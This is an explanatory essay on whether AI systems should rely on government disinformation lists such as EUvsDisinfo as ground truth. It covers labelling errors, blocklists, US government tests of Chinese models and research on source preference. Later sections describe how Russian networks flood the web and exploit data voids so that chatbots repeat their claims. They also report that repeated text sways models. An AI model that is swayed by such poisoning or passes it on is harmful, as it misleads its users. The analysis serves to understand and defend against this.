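# Should AI systems treat government disinformation lists as ground truth?

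## What are government disinformation lists, and what do they record?

A government disinformation list is a public list on which a state or an intergovernmental body names claims, news outlets, people or storylines that it regards as disinformation or propaganda. The governments of France, Russia, China, Turkey and India all publish such lists. The best known is EUvsDisinfo, a database that the European Union's diplomatic service has run since 2015. Its makers intended it for journalists, officials and the general public, but people who build and test AI systems also use it because it is large, free and searchable. Some researchers train software on its entries, and some evaluators check chatbot answers against it. In doing so they treat the list as ground truth, the machine-learning term for labels that a developer takes as correct when training or scoring a system. Whether they are right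 to do this depends first on what a listing (one entry on such a list) records.

### One entry in EUvsDisinfo

An entry from 15 July 2025 is titled "Ukrainian children are Zelenskyy's main export commodity". A copy of the database on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, preserves the full entry. The entry first summarises the claim that people around President Zelenskyy prepare papers for children to go abroad and that Western wholesalers or paedophiles then buy the children, all under the supervision of Ukraine's commissioner for children's rights. It then links to the article, which appeared on a German-language site in the news-pravda.com family, and to an archived snapshot, so readers can still check the text if the publisher deletes it.

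The longest part is the rebuttal. Its writers say the article belongs to a recurring pro-Kremlin storyline that draws attention away from Russia's own removal of Ukrainian children, and that the outlets spreading such stories offer no evidence. They cite the arrest warrants that the International Criminal Court issued in March 2023 for Vladimir Putin and for Maria Lvova-Belova, Russia's commissioner for children's rights, and they link to material from the United Nations, Human Rights Watch and others. Five older entries with similar claims follow. The remaining fields, used for sorting, are the date, the language (German), the country concerned (Ukraine) and the topic tags, including "Stealing children", "Conspiracy theory" and "War crimes".

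The copy has thirteen columns for each entry, and none of them gives a verdict such as "false", "misleading" or "unproven". The judgement lies in including the story in the database, and readers have to work out from the rebuttal which judgement it was. In this entry, the writers argue mainly from the allegation's resemblance to earlier stories and from the lack of evidence, rather than examining it piece by piece. That is a fair way to deal with an accusation this lurid, but it is different from checking a statement against a record.

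The number of articles per entry also varies, from none to 232 in the Hugging Face copy. Sinelnik and Hovy (2024), in *Narratives at Conflict*, describe the database as organised by storyline. Each report centres on an event or topic and links to articles that repeat the storyline. They collected the linked articles in Russian, French, Spanish and Italian up to May 2023, dropped very short pieces and social media posts, and ended with 8,059 texts, 6,564 of them in Russian.

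### Who makes the database

The European Council, where the heads of state or government of the EU's members meet, decided on 19 and 20 March 2015 that the EU needed to challenge Russia's ongoing disinformation campaigns. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, then set up the East StratCom (strategic communication) Task Force. According to EEAS's *EUvsDisinfo* (2019), a look back at the project's early years, the team began with seven people, and the first case it logged was a story that students in Lviv who used Russian social networks would fail their exams. Pro-Kremlin media had exaggerated one lecturer's personal post, and the university denied the story. National governments lent the unit most of its staff, and it first received money from the EU budget in 2018.

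Two features of this mandate affect the data. The task force looks for pro-Kremlin messages, so the database holds no systematic record of false claims from anyone else, including EU governments. The task force also promotes EU policies and values in the countries to the EU's east and supports independent media there.

The database had over 6,500 cases by October 2019. It passed 8,000 in April 2020, and EUvsDisinfo's *Figure of the Week* (2020) put its growth at about 60 new cases a week. It passed 17,000 shortly before June 2024, with about half of all cases targeting Ukraine in some way (EUvsDisinfo, *17 000*, 2024). *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 19,455 cases on 2 October 2025. The latest official figure, from the EEAS (2026) report on its work in 2025, is more than 19,500 at the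 end of that year.

Those figures work out to roughly 41 new cases a week between April 2020 and June 2024, and roughly 35 a week from then until October 2025. The pace fell during a period in which, by the task force's own account, the Russian state and pro-Kremlin media system grew and produced a flood of material about the war. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much disinformation exists. It probably reflects how much a small team can write up, and the task force itself calls the 17,000 cases a tiny fraction of the whole. A story's absence from the database is almost no evidence of whether it is true.

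### What a listing asserts

In a notice at the foot of EUvsDisinfo's web pages, including *Figure of the Week*, the task force describes its cases as messages that it has identified as giving a "partial, distorted, or false" picture of reality and that spread key pro-Kremlin messages. It warns that a case does not necessarily imply that the outlet is linked to the Kremlin, has a pro-Kremlin editorial stance, or "intentionally sought to disinform". The publications do not represent an official EU position and are based on media reporting and the task force's own analysis. The task force changed how it describes outlets in 2018, after it had wrongly listed three Dutch articles.

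On a Russian-language page for researchers (EUvsDisinfo's *Исследования*), the task force describes its cases as "originating in pro-Kremlin outlets", which seems to conflict with the notice. The two could both be true if a story starts in a pro-Kremlin outlet and others, innocently or not, then pick it up, but the entry has no field to show whether a given article started the story or picked it up.

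Under the notice's wording, a story must be false or partial, and it must also spread a key pro-Kremlin message. "False" is a demanding standard, but "partial" excludes almost nothing, since every news report leaves things out. Whether a partial story qualifies therefore depends on whether it spreads a key pro-Kremlin message. That condition concerns whom the story serves, and a true story can serve the Kremlin.

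Other entries from the same week of July 2025 show how much the material varies. One concerns a Spanish-language article arguing that American weapons prolong the war, ruin Ukraine and may end up with terrorists. A fact-checker could settle only the part about terrorists, and the rebuttal on that point links to three earlier entries. The rest is a forecast and a policy opinion. The task force replies that talk of escalation ignores Russia's responsibility for the invasion, but that responsibility doesn't make the forecast false. Another entry concerns a claim by Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, that NATO is turning Moldova into a battering ram. The task force replies that the SVR offers no evidence and has a history of faked or missing proof. A system that recorded the SVR's claim as false would still have to separate the allegation, which the task force disputes, from the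 undisputed fact that the SVR made it.

The hardest of these cases involves Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukraine's military intelligence. The listed story, by the Russian state broadcaster RT, is that Budanov said Ukraine needs a ceasefire by the end of 2025. In its rebuttal, the task force calls this a deliberate distortion of an interview with Bloomberg. Budanov had told Bloomberg that a ceasefire must come "as soon as possible and well before the end of this year", and had never used the words "Ukraine needs". The two wordings do differ, because "Ukraine needs a ceasefire" suggests a country close to defeat. In the second paragraph of *Ukraine needs ceasefire by end of 2025*, right after introducing the interview, RT describes Ukrainian troops as steadily losing ground. But RT also printed Budanov's actual sentence, and the Kazakh outlet Orda.kz, which the entry doesn't list, ran much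 the same headline, *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Chief Says Ceasefire Should Come Before Year’s End*. If a chatbot had this entry stored as a falsehood and a user asked whether Budanov wanted a ceasefire before 2026, the answer "no, that is disinformation" would be wrong.

An EUvsDisinfo entry records that the task force found a story in certain articles, judged its picture of events to be partial, distorted or false, and judged that it carried a pro-Kremlin message. An entry therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the story is false, though many in the database clearly are, including the one about the sale of children. Each entry also gives reasons and sources that anyone can check, which strengthens the case for using the list. But the reasons are in the text of the rebuttal, so a user who keeps only the fact that a story is listed loses them. Researchers tend to use the list this way.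 For example, *PCoT* (2025), a paper on detecting fake news with language models, accepted the database's evaluation of each case and added no annotation of its own.

### Disinformation, misinformation, propaganda and FIMI

Part of the trouble is that officials and researchers use several terms for similar things. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2018, whose definition Modzelewski and colleagues adopt, defines it slightly differently, requiring an intention to cause public harm or make a profit. Misinformation is false or misleading content spread without intent to deceive. Someone who believes the story about the sale of children and forwards it is spreading misinformation, even if the person who invented it was spreading disinformation.

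Propaganda is communication meant to advance a cause or a state, and it can be true. In April 1943 German radio announced that mass graves of Polish officers lay in the Katyn forest and accused the Soviet secret police of the killings. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, publicized the story heavily because he hoped to split Poland and the Western Allies from the Soviet Union. The accusation was correct, although the Soviet government blamed the Germans until 1990.

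Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is the EU's own term, and it has been the usual one in Brussels since about 2021. EEAS (2021), a paper on terminology, proposed defining it as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and those behind it may be states, non-state groups or proxies. The content does not have to be untrue. In 2016, Russian military intelligence officers broke into the computers of the US Democratic National Committee and released its emails through invented characters, including a supposed lone Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0. The emails were largely genuine, but the operation fits the later definition of FIMI because foreign officers stole them, hid behind false identities and timed the release for an election.

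EUvsDisinfo does not fit neatly under any of these terms. The EEAS reports the database's case count as part of its work on FIMI, and the database has "disinformation" in its name. But disinformation requires intent, FIMI requires intent and coordination, and the notice on the site disclaims any finding of intent on the outlet's part. An entry by itself therefore does not establish that the linked article was disinformation or FIMI, although either may well be true.

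### Kinds of list, and what follows from a listing

EUvsDisinfo is a claim list, and its entries are single statements, stories or articles. France produced an outlet list in February 2024, when VIGINUM, the state agency that monitors foreign interference online, identified 193 websites in a pro-Russian network it named Portal Kombat. The German site in the entry about Ukrainian children belongs to the same network, which is now usually called Pravda. An outlet list covers everything its outlets publish, so it includes an accurate football result on one of these sites as well as the fabricated stories.

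A narrative list holds recurring storylines. The task force keeps a short one alongside its database, and EUvsDisinfo gives the headings as "Threatened Values", "Lost Sovereignty", "Imminent Collapse", "The Elites vs the People", "Nazis" and "Hahaganda", its word for propaganda by ridicule. Some of these are too broad to be true or false. For example, politicians with no connection to Russia also tell voters that elites ignore the people, and sometimes they are right.

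Some government disinformation lists name people. In July 2022 the Center for Countering Disinformation, a Ukrainian state body, published a list of foreign public figures who in its view promoted narratives consistent with Russian propaganda. It included the political scientist John Mearsheimer and the American senator Rand Paul. Mearsheimer's argument that NATO enlargement provoked the war is contested in international relations, and the list's heading was broad enough to cover it without anyone having to show a factual error. The center now works closely with the EU, and in June 2026 it published a joint study with the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), *Analytical Report on FIMI Threats*.

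The consequences of a listing vary as much as the contents of the lists. An EUvsDisinfo entry brings publicity, which readers may act on, but has no legal effect. Under a 2019 Singaporean law against online falsehoods, a minister can order a person or platform to put a correction notice on a post, though the post itself may stay up. The most severe consequence is a legal ban. EUvsDisinfo (2026) reported that on 21 April 2026 the EU sanctioned the outlet Euromore and Pravfond, a Russian foundation for compatriots abroad, for influence operations aimed at European audiences. Such sanctions freeze the target's assets and forbid anyone in the EU to provide it with money. The EU had already suspended the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022.

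A developer who adopts a list also adopts the purpose it was made for. An official drafting a sanctions listing needs to show what an organisation did and for whom, and can do that without proving any particular article wrong. Someone compiling a claim list is writing about the article itself. The two kinds of entry look alike once they are reduced to rows in a spreadsheet.

### Who else keeps such lists

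Democracies, authoritarian states and countries in between issue disinformation lists. The table gives seven issuers and a paraphrase of the test each applies.

| Issuer | What it lists | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| European Union: East StratCom Task Force (EUvsDisinfo) | Stories in the media, with links to articles | Partial, distorted or false picture that spreads key pro-Kremlin messages |
| France: VIGINUM | Foreign online operations, with the sites and accounts behind them | Foreign involvement; massive, deliberate and artificial or automated spread of plainly inaccurate or misleading claims; likely harm to the nation's fundamental interests |
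| Russia: Foreign Ministry | Foreign press articles, which the ministry stamps "fake" | The ministry considers that the article contains false information about Russia |
| China: joint rumour-refuting platform | Online rumours, mostly on domestic matters | A rumour that an authority, state media or an expert has refuted |
| Turkey: Directorate of Communications | Claims in the press and on social media, in a weekly disinformation bulletin | The directorate considers the claim untrue or manipulative |
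| India: fact-check unit of the Press Information Bureau | Claims about the central government and its schemes | The claim conflicts with what government sources confirm; ratings include "fake" and "misleading" |
| Singapore: office for the 2019 online falsehoods law | Statements that have drawn a ministerial order | A false statement of fact, where a minister finds action to be in the public interest |

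France's criterion differs most from the others. It comes from the 2021 decree that created VIGINUM, and most of its conditions concern who is behind a campaign and how they spread it. Inaccurate or misleading content is one condition among several, so a false claim by a French citizen falls outside the criterion however widely it spreads. The Chinese platform's word, "rumour", ordinarily means an unconfirmed report. Some unconfirmed reports turn out to be true, so the reliability of an entry there depends entirely on who refuted the rumour.

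The issuers also differ in how much they explain. When the Russian ministry opened its page in 2017, it put a red stamp on articles from outlets such as the *New York Times* and added a stock sentence saying the information did not correspond to reality, without explaining what was wrong. Readers can only decide whether to believe the ministry. EUvsDisinfo's rebuttals are far more useful, and a developer would have good reason to prefer the European format even without knowing which government was behind each.

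In several of these schemes, governments rule on claims about themselves. The Indian unit checks claims about the government it belongs to, and in 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a rule that would have given such a unit's findings force against online platforms. The Russian ministry and the Turkish directorate judge what others publish about their own states, and the White House now runs a page about American news coverage it dislikes. A government can be right about such claims and often knows the facts better than anyone else (the Indian government knows whether a subsidy exists, for example), but it also has the most to gain from a wrong listing.

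More governments are setting up bodies that could issue disinformation lists. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), the newsletter of a Brussels organisation that researches disinformation, reported in October that Poland had opened a national centre against disinformation, Austria was planning one against foreign manipulation, and France had formed an "information strike force" to protect the reputation of French companies abroad. Britain's new National Centre for Information Defence was already facing accusations of censorship and calls for the government to spell out what it would and would not do. If these bodies begin to publish lists, each will have its own remit, and it would be strange to give the same label to a French listing made to protect a company's reputation and a forged story about the sale of children.

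## Where in an AI system can such a list be used?

A developer can use a government list to choose a model's training text, label examples for a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories), keep a chatbot away from certain websites, give a chatbot an authority to cite, or grade a chatbot's answers in a test. A wrong listing does different damage in each case, and a user's chance of noticing the error ranges from fairly good to almost none. The damage also depends heavily on whether the developer treats the list as ground truth.

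### Ground truth

The term "ground truth" comes from mapping, where people who interpret aerial photographs check their reading by sending someone to look at the ground. In machine learning, labels take the place of that visit. Suppose a developer has 10,000 articles, each labelled "disinformation" or "trustworthy", and wants software to sort new ones. During training, the model gives each article a probability of being disinformation, and an algorithm compares this with the label and adjusts the model to narrow the gap. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled category. For an article labelled "disinformation", the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave that category a probability of 90%, and about 2.3 if it gave 10%.

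The penalty is calculated the same way when the label is wrong. A model that correctly gave an accurate article only a 10% chance of being disinformation still gets the large penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the model towards the wrong label.

Scoring a system against such a list has the same weakness. The developer sets some labelled articles aside, runs the finished system on them and counts how often it agrees with the labels. If 50 labels in a test of 1,000 are wrong, a system that is always right scores 95% and one that reproduces every mistake scores 100%, so someone who sees only the scores will pick the worse system. Researchers who make their own labels often have several people label the same items and report how often they agree, which gives readers some idea of the error. A developer who takes labels from a government list usually gets one decision per entry and no agreement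 rate.

Developers still have good reasons to use the lists. They need labels, and few can pay people who read Russian, Georgian and Arabic to research thousands of stories. Crowdworkers and language models also make mistakes, and they usually don't provide a page of sources for each decision.

### Strong and weak reliance

A developer who treats a list as ground truth relies on it strongly, meaning that the entry decides the system's output. Under weak reliance, the entry is one input among several, and other evidence can outweigh it. Reliance is strong if the output would stay the same even when everything else the system could find contradicted the entry. For example, a chatbot that stored the Budanov entry as a falsehood would deny the story even if it also had the Bloomberg interview, whereas one that read the two together could identify what Budanov had said.

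The difference between treating a list as ground truth and treating it as evidence is one of degree. A system that in principle weighs everything may give an official entry so much weight that nothing outweighs it. Relying heavily on a list is sometimes sensible, for instance when it covers sites that copy their articles from elsewhere, because a wrong entry then does readers very little harm.

### Training text and training labels

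Developers collect most of a language model's text from the web and discard much of it before training. A developer who wanted less propaganda in a model could drop every page from a listed domain, or pages that resemble listed articles. One wrong entry on a claim list hardly matters here, because it removes a handful of pages out of billions, but a wrong entry on an outlet list removes everything the outlet published. If the outlet is one of the few that cover a small region, the model will have less information about that region.

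Blunt filters have had side effects like this before. When Google built the C4 training dataset from a 2019 copy of the web, it dropped any page that contained a word from a list of obscene terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that this filter had removed a disproportionate amount of text by and about minorities. Even correct listings could cause trouble, since a model trained on very few pro-Kremlin articles is probably worse at recognising their storylines when a user pastes one in.

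Users have almost no chance of noticing a wrong entry in a list used to filter training data. They could see only that the model knows little about something, which can happen for many reasons, and the companies behind the leading chatbots don't publish full lists of what they trained on or left out.

A list can also supply the labels for a classifier, as EUvsDisinfo has for several research groups. A classifier learns features that the listed articles share, so an error in the list can affect articles that no government listed. A single wrong entry among thousands changes little, but wrong entries that have something in common are dangerous. If the compilers had wrongly listed a few dozen accurate reports about corruption in Ukraine, the classifier might learn to flag other accurate reports on that subject.

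Platforms act on the output of classifiers at great scale. According to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, TikTok said that automated systems took down 97% of the content it removed between January and April 2026. That figure covers all prohibited content and isn't specific to government lists, but it gives an idea of how often software acts before a person looks. A user whose post is wrongly removed will usually notice. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the platform to tell the user why it removed the post and whether it used automated means. The platform doesn't have to disclose the examples it used to train the software, so the user could learn that a classifier flagged the post without learning that the classifier was trained on a government list.

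### Blocking sources and citing the list

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The software turns the user's question into a search, keeps a few of the pages it finds, and has the model write an answer from them. A developer can add a blocklist to this process, called retrieval, so that the software discards any page from a listed domain before the model reads it.

A blocklist is easy to run and update, and it does not need a model to judge anything. It works well for sites like the Pravda network's, which mostly republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels. It works less well when the outlet itself is the subject. If a user asks what RT wrote about Budanov, a chatbot that blocks RT has to rely on other people's descriptions, including the EUvsDisinfo entry, and could not discover that RT had printed Budanov's actual sentence.

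Some developers do the reverse and list only the sources they allow. NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, launched a chatbot in June 2026 that uses only about 12,000 outlets its analysts consider reliable. EU DisinfoLab reports that the company also connected the chatbot to its own database of debunked claims. NewsGuard isn't a government, but its chatbot shows that a list can control nearly everything a chatbot draws on. Users at least know about the restriction, because it is the product's main selling point.

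Users of an ordinary chatbot would have a hard time finding out where it uses such a list. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) describes the logic AI assistants use to include or exclude news outlets as opaque. A reader can inspect the links under an answer, but can't tell whether the software blocked a missing site, ranked it low or never found it.

The chatbot can also fetch an entry and cite it, and its wording then determines how strongly it relies on the list. If the listing is wrong, "This story is false" repeats the mistake, even with a link to the entry, while "The EU's diplomatic service lists this story as disinformation, on the grounds that no evidence supports it" is still true. Users are more likely to notice an error this way than in any other use of a list, because they can open the link and read the rebuttal.

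That assumes the link leads to the list. Velora, a company that builds an AI research agent, tested its own product and those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, and found that all of them sometimes retrieve a correct fact but cite a blog or content farm instead of the original source. EU DisinfoLab reports that this happened in 5% of research briefs for the best product and nearly half for the worst. Similarly, if a news site repeats a government's listing and a chatbot cites the news site, the government's verdict could look like independent reporting to the user.

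### The list as an answer key

To test whether chatbots spread propaganda, an evaluator needs a list of propaganda to check their answers against. The fullest example of a government running such a test comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

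*U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (Pakistan Today, July 2025) described a government memo. According to the memo, the State and Commerce Departments were already asking Chinese models a standard set of questions, in Chinese and English, to see how closely the answers matched Beijing's positions. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its later test may well have grown out of these evaluations.

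CAISI published its first results on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured ability, cost or security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, on the political questions, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Party narratives as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 aligned with misleading talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

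In outline, each question comes with a set of "narrative flags", the talking points that a model might repeat. The score is the share of these flags that the model's answers align with. A US agency therefore decided which narratives counted. In its announcement, NIST did not name the people who wrote the narratives or explain how they established that each was inaccurate. It said that some of the 19 benchmarks were private ones that CAISI had built with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

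CAISI's next report makes it harder to tell what the test measures. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, in four languages and with a larger set of questions and flags. It reported that the model aligned with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, much the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, and with 7% in English. It also reported that the model was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. It warned against comparing these scores with the earlier ones. CAISI defined its "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of talking points that a model aligns with. A talking point does not have to be inaccurate to count under this definition, and the chart presents the same number as a measure of censorship.

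A model can repeat a government's talking points without saying anything false, and it can be censored without repeating any. Chinese officials like to say that their country has lifted nearly 800 million people out of extreme poverty, and the World Bank gives much the same figure. If an answer key flagged that claim, a model would lose marks for agreeing with the World Bank. Other talking points are false. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article by a former State Department official, gives the example of Chinese models denying that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened. A model that refused to discuss Tiananmen at all would be censored in the ordinary sense, but it would not have repeated a talking point.

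The American models were scored against the same key as DeepSeek's, which helps show how much wrong entries would matter. If some of the flagged narratives were accurate and well-informed models of any origin tended to repeat them, the errors would raise every score, and the true gap between DeepSeek and the others would be wider in relative terms than the reported one. If mainly Chinese models repeated them, the errors would exaggerate the gap. For V3.1 in Chinese, roughly four-fifths of what CAISI flagged would have to be accurate before the score fell to the American level, which is hard to believe. So DeepSeek's model probably does lean towards Party narratives in Chinese. The English gap, 5% against 2 to 3%, is much smaller, and a modest number of wrong entries could explain it.

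Politicians treated the result as more settled than CAISI did. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that CAISI called its results preliminary and said that including a model implied no endorsement. In the official announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* quoted Representative Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. The article in Just Security goes further. It proposes that the US government treat ideological alignment with a foreign adversary as a measurable property, set thresholds for it in testing standards, and use the test results as grounds for restricting Chinese models. Under this proposal, a company's right to sell a model would depend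 partly on the answer key.

A wrong entry in CAISI's key harms the developer whose model gets a worse score than it deserves, and buyers who rely on the score. People chatting with DeepSeek's model have no way of noticing the error and would not be harmed by it directly, but later users may be affected if developers train their models to do better on the test. Outsiders could find a wrong entry by reading the flagged narratives next to sample answers, which is a good argument for publishing both.

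No comparable scores have followed in 2026. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, science, reasoning and mathematics, none of which dealt with political narratives. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from July, covers abilities, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also from July, covers only hacking.

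These gaps make one widely repeated conclusion doubtful. According to the Just Security article, CAISI has found that alignment with the Party increases with every new Chinese model, in Mandarin, English and other languages. But on CAISI's page about Kimi K2 Thinking, that model is as aligned as an older DeepSeek model in Chinese and less aligned in English, and the three reports from 2026 contain no alignment scores that could show a trend.

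The silence seems to have a political cause, although the published record doesn't settle it. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August 2026 about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) asked whether the centre would still test future Chinese models for these. By November the centre had stopped publishing research altogether and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems as part of its job. A developer or journalist who depended on the scores would therefore have lost them, apparently for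 reasons unrelated to their quality.

A private evaluation for the testing company Vals AI, *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), fills part of the gap. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions, in several languages and with different descriptions of who was asking. He scored the answers from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean". An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with official Chinese positions, describes the Chinese government positively by Western liberal-democratic standards, or favours government authority on a question of values.

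This measures political position and doesn't need an official ruling on what is true. Ozerov states the standpoint he scores from, so a reader who doesn't share it can still use the number. The results were mixed. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered that it does, and that the United Nations, journalists and academics had documented the violations extensively.

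China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes Chinese benchmarks for political correctness, and reports that developers have run models such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen through special Chinese tests that have not been used on Western models. If a developer tuned a model to do well on a test of loyalty to the Party, the model would presumably do badly on CAISI's test. Each score would accurately measure how often the model agreed with its test's answer key, but not how often the model was right.

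### Reliance that nobody designed

A chatbot may defer to government sources even if its developer has not used a list such as EUvsDisinfo. Models learn from human writing, in which people often treat official sources as authoritative, and a model may do the same when two retrieved pages disagree.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* on 13 models whose weights anyone can download. To measure the effect of the source alone, they used invented data. They started with 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings, events and organisations, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters. This gave them 7,440 pairs of tables that contradicted each other on one fact, with both versions equally plausible. They also invented four kinds of source: government agencies ("Civil Registry of" a fictional town), newspapers,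 named individuals and social media users.

The researchers first gave a model two conflicting tables without sources, asked it to choose between answers A and B, and recorded the probability it gave to each. They then repeated the question with a source attached to each table and took the change in probability as the model's source preference. If a model gave A a 50% chance when the tables were anonymous and 65% when A came from a registry and B from a social media user, its preference for the registry would be 15 percentage points. They ran every pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer for its position.

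The models agreed closely. Overall they ranked government above newspapers, and newspapers above individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either of the other two. The right answer was that nobody could tell, but when the researchers added "Can't be answered" as an option, most models still usually picked a side. Seven of the 13 gave that option less than a 3% chance when the tables had no sources.

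Repetition changed which source the models preferred. When the social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, every model switched to the social media version, although both copies came from the same user. The average shift was about 30 points. Two different users with a table each produced a shift of about 34 points, but a single table with both users' names on it produced a shift of only about 6, and the models still preferred the government's version. The models responded to repeated text much more than to the number of people behind it. This is a serious weakness against operations like the Pravda network, which publish the same story on many sites.

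Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then retrained a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original model gave when it appeared once. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the repetition effect by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original source preference. Although the aim was to fix repetition, the combination also raised the model's preference for government over social media from 3.4 points to 9.1.

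The ranking supports only limited conclusions. A civil registry is the best source for a date of birth, so a model that prefers it is behaving sensibly. A diplomatic service's view of a hostile state's media is a different kind of statement, and the experiment didn't test whether models defer to it as much. The questions were in English and multiple-choice, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, well behind the chatbots most people use now. The small model's 3.4-point preference also indicates very weak reliance. Schuster and colleagues say that no perfect ranking of sources exists, and that although trust in institutions is generally good, interest groups can capture an institution.

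Some evidence comes from chatbots in everyday use. *When AI Systems Select the News*, published in July 2026 by the Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation, is based on 675 queries to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Perplexity in Germany. According to *The New Gatekeepers*, an account of the study by the communications agency Fink & Fuchs, the researchers asked for the latest developments in domestic politics, foreign affairs, business, climate and migration, requested links, and collected 4,811 citations, about seven per answer.

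According to EU DisinfoLab, ChatGPT and Perplexity mostly cited journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI summaries relied more heavily on government and civil society sources. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this difference was deliberate. Relying on a government source isn't always a fault, since a ministry's website is the right place to learn what is in the ministry's bill, though it is a worse place to learn whether the bill is working.

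The study also found that Claude cited domains from the Pravda network several times. A tendency to cite official sources therefore did not keep Russian propaganda out of the answers, though a simple blocklist based on the French government's findings might have. A user who asked for links, as the researchers did, could have spotted a Pravda address under an answer. The lean towards government sources is harder to see, because a link to a ministry looks normal under any one answer, and it took hundreds of queries to show that some chatbots cite such sources more than others.

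## How often do chatbots repeat or cite state propaganda?

The practical argument for giving an AI system a government list is that chatbots pass on state propaganda and a list would stop some of it. Since early 2025, several organisations have measured how often this happens, and their figures range from 5% of answers to about half. Much of the gap comes from what they counted. A chatbot may assert a false claim as fact. It may cite a source that a government has listed, even in an answer that is accurate or rejects the false claim. Or it may fetch a listed source because the user asked for it. A blocklist affects each of these differently.

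### How propaganda gets into an answer

Most of the concern is about the Pravda network, a group of websites that VIGINUM exposed in 2024. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), the network started in April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs it. Its sites republish other people's material in dozens of languages, under names such as NATO.News-Pravda.com. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. NewsGuard counted 6.3 million for 2025.

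Hardly anyone reads the Pravda network's articles. One of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month, and its Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the articles were meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark doesn't establish that the people running the Pravda network had the same idea. Russian influence campaigns also tend to exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets, and an enormous article count would serve that purpose just as well.

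Flooding the web could affect a chatbot in two ways. If a developer's crawler collects the network's pages, they become part of the training text, and a model trained on thousands of repetitions of a claim may treat it as common knowledge. The chatbot could also find the pages when it searches the web, if they rank well for the user's question. The second route is much faster. In early 2025 one chatbot told NewsGuard that fighters of Ukraine's Azov unit had reportedly burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February. The video of the burning was fake. NewsGuard published its results about two weeks after the article's date, and no company trains and releases a model that quickly, so the chatbot must have found the article by searching. Most of the audits use stories only weeks or months old, so they mainly test search.

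The other suspected cause is a data void, a subject on which few reliable pages exist, so a search returns whatever there is. Invented news naturally creates data voids. Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, made up a story that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had bought a Boeing 747 to convert into a "doomsday plane". The purchase never happened, so at first no newspaper had an article about it. When Blachez (2026), in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, asked Le Chat about the story, the chatbot confirmed it and cited an article on EUInfo.net, a fake news site registered one day before the article appeared.

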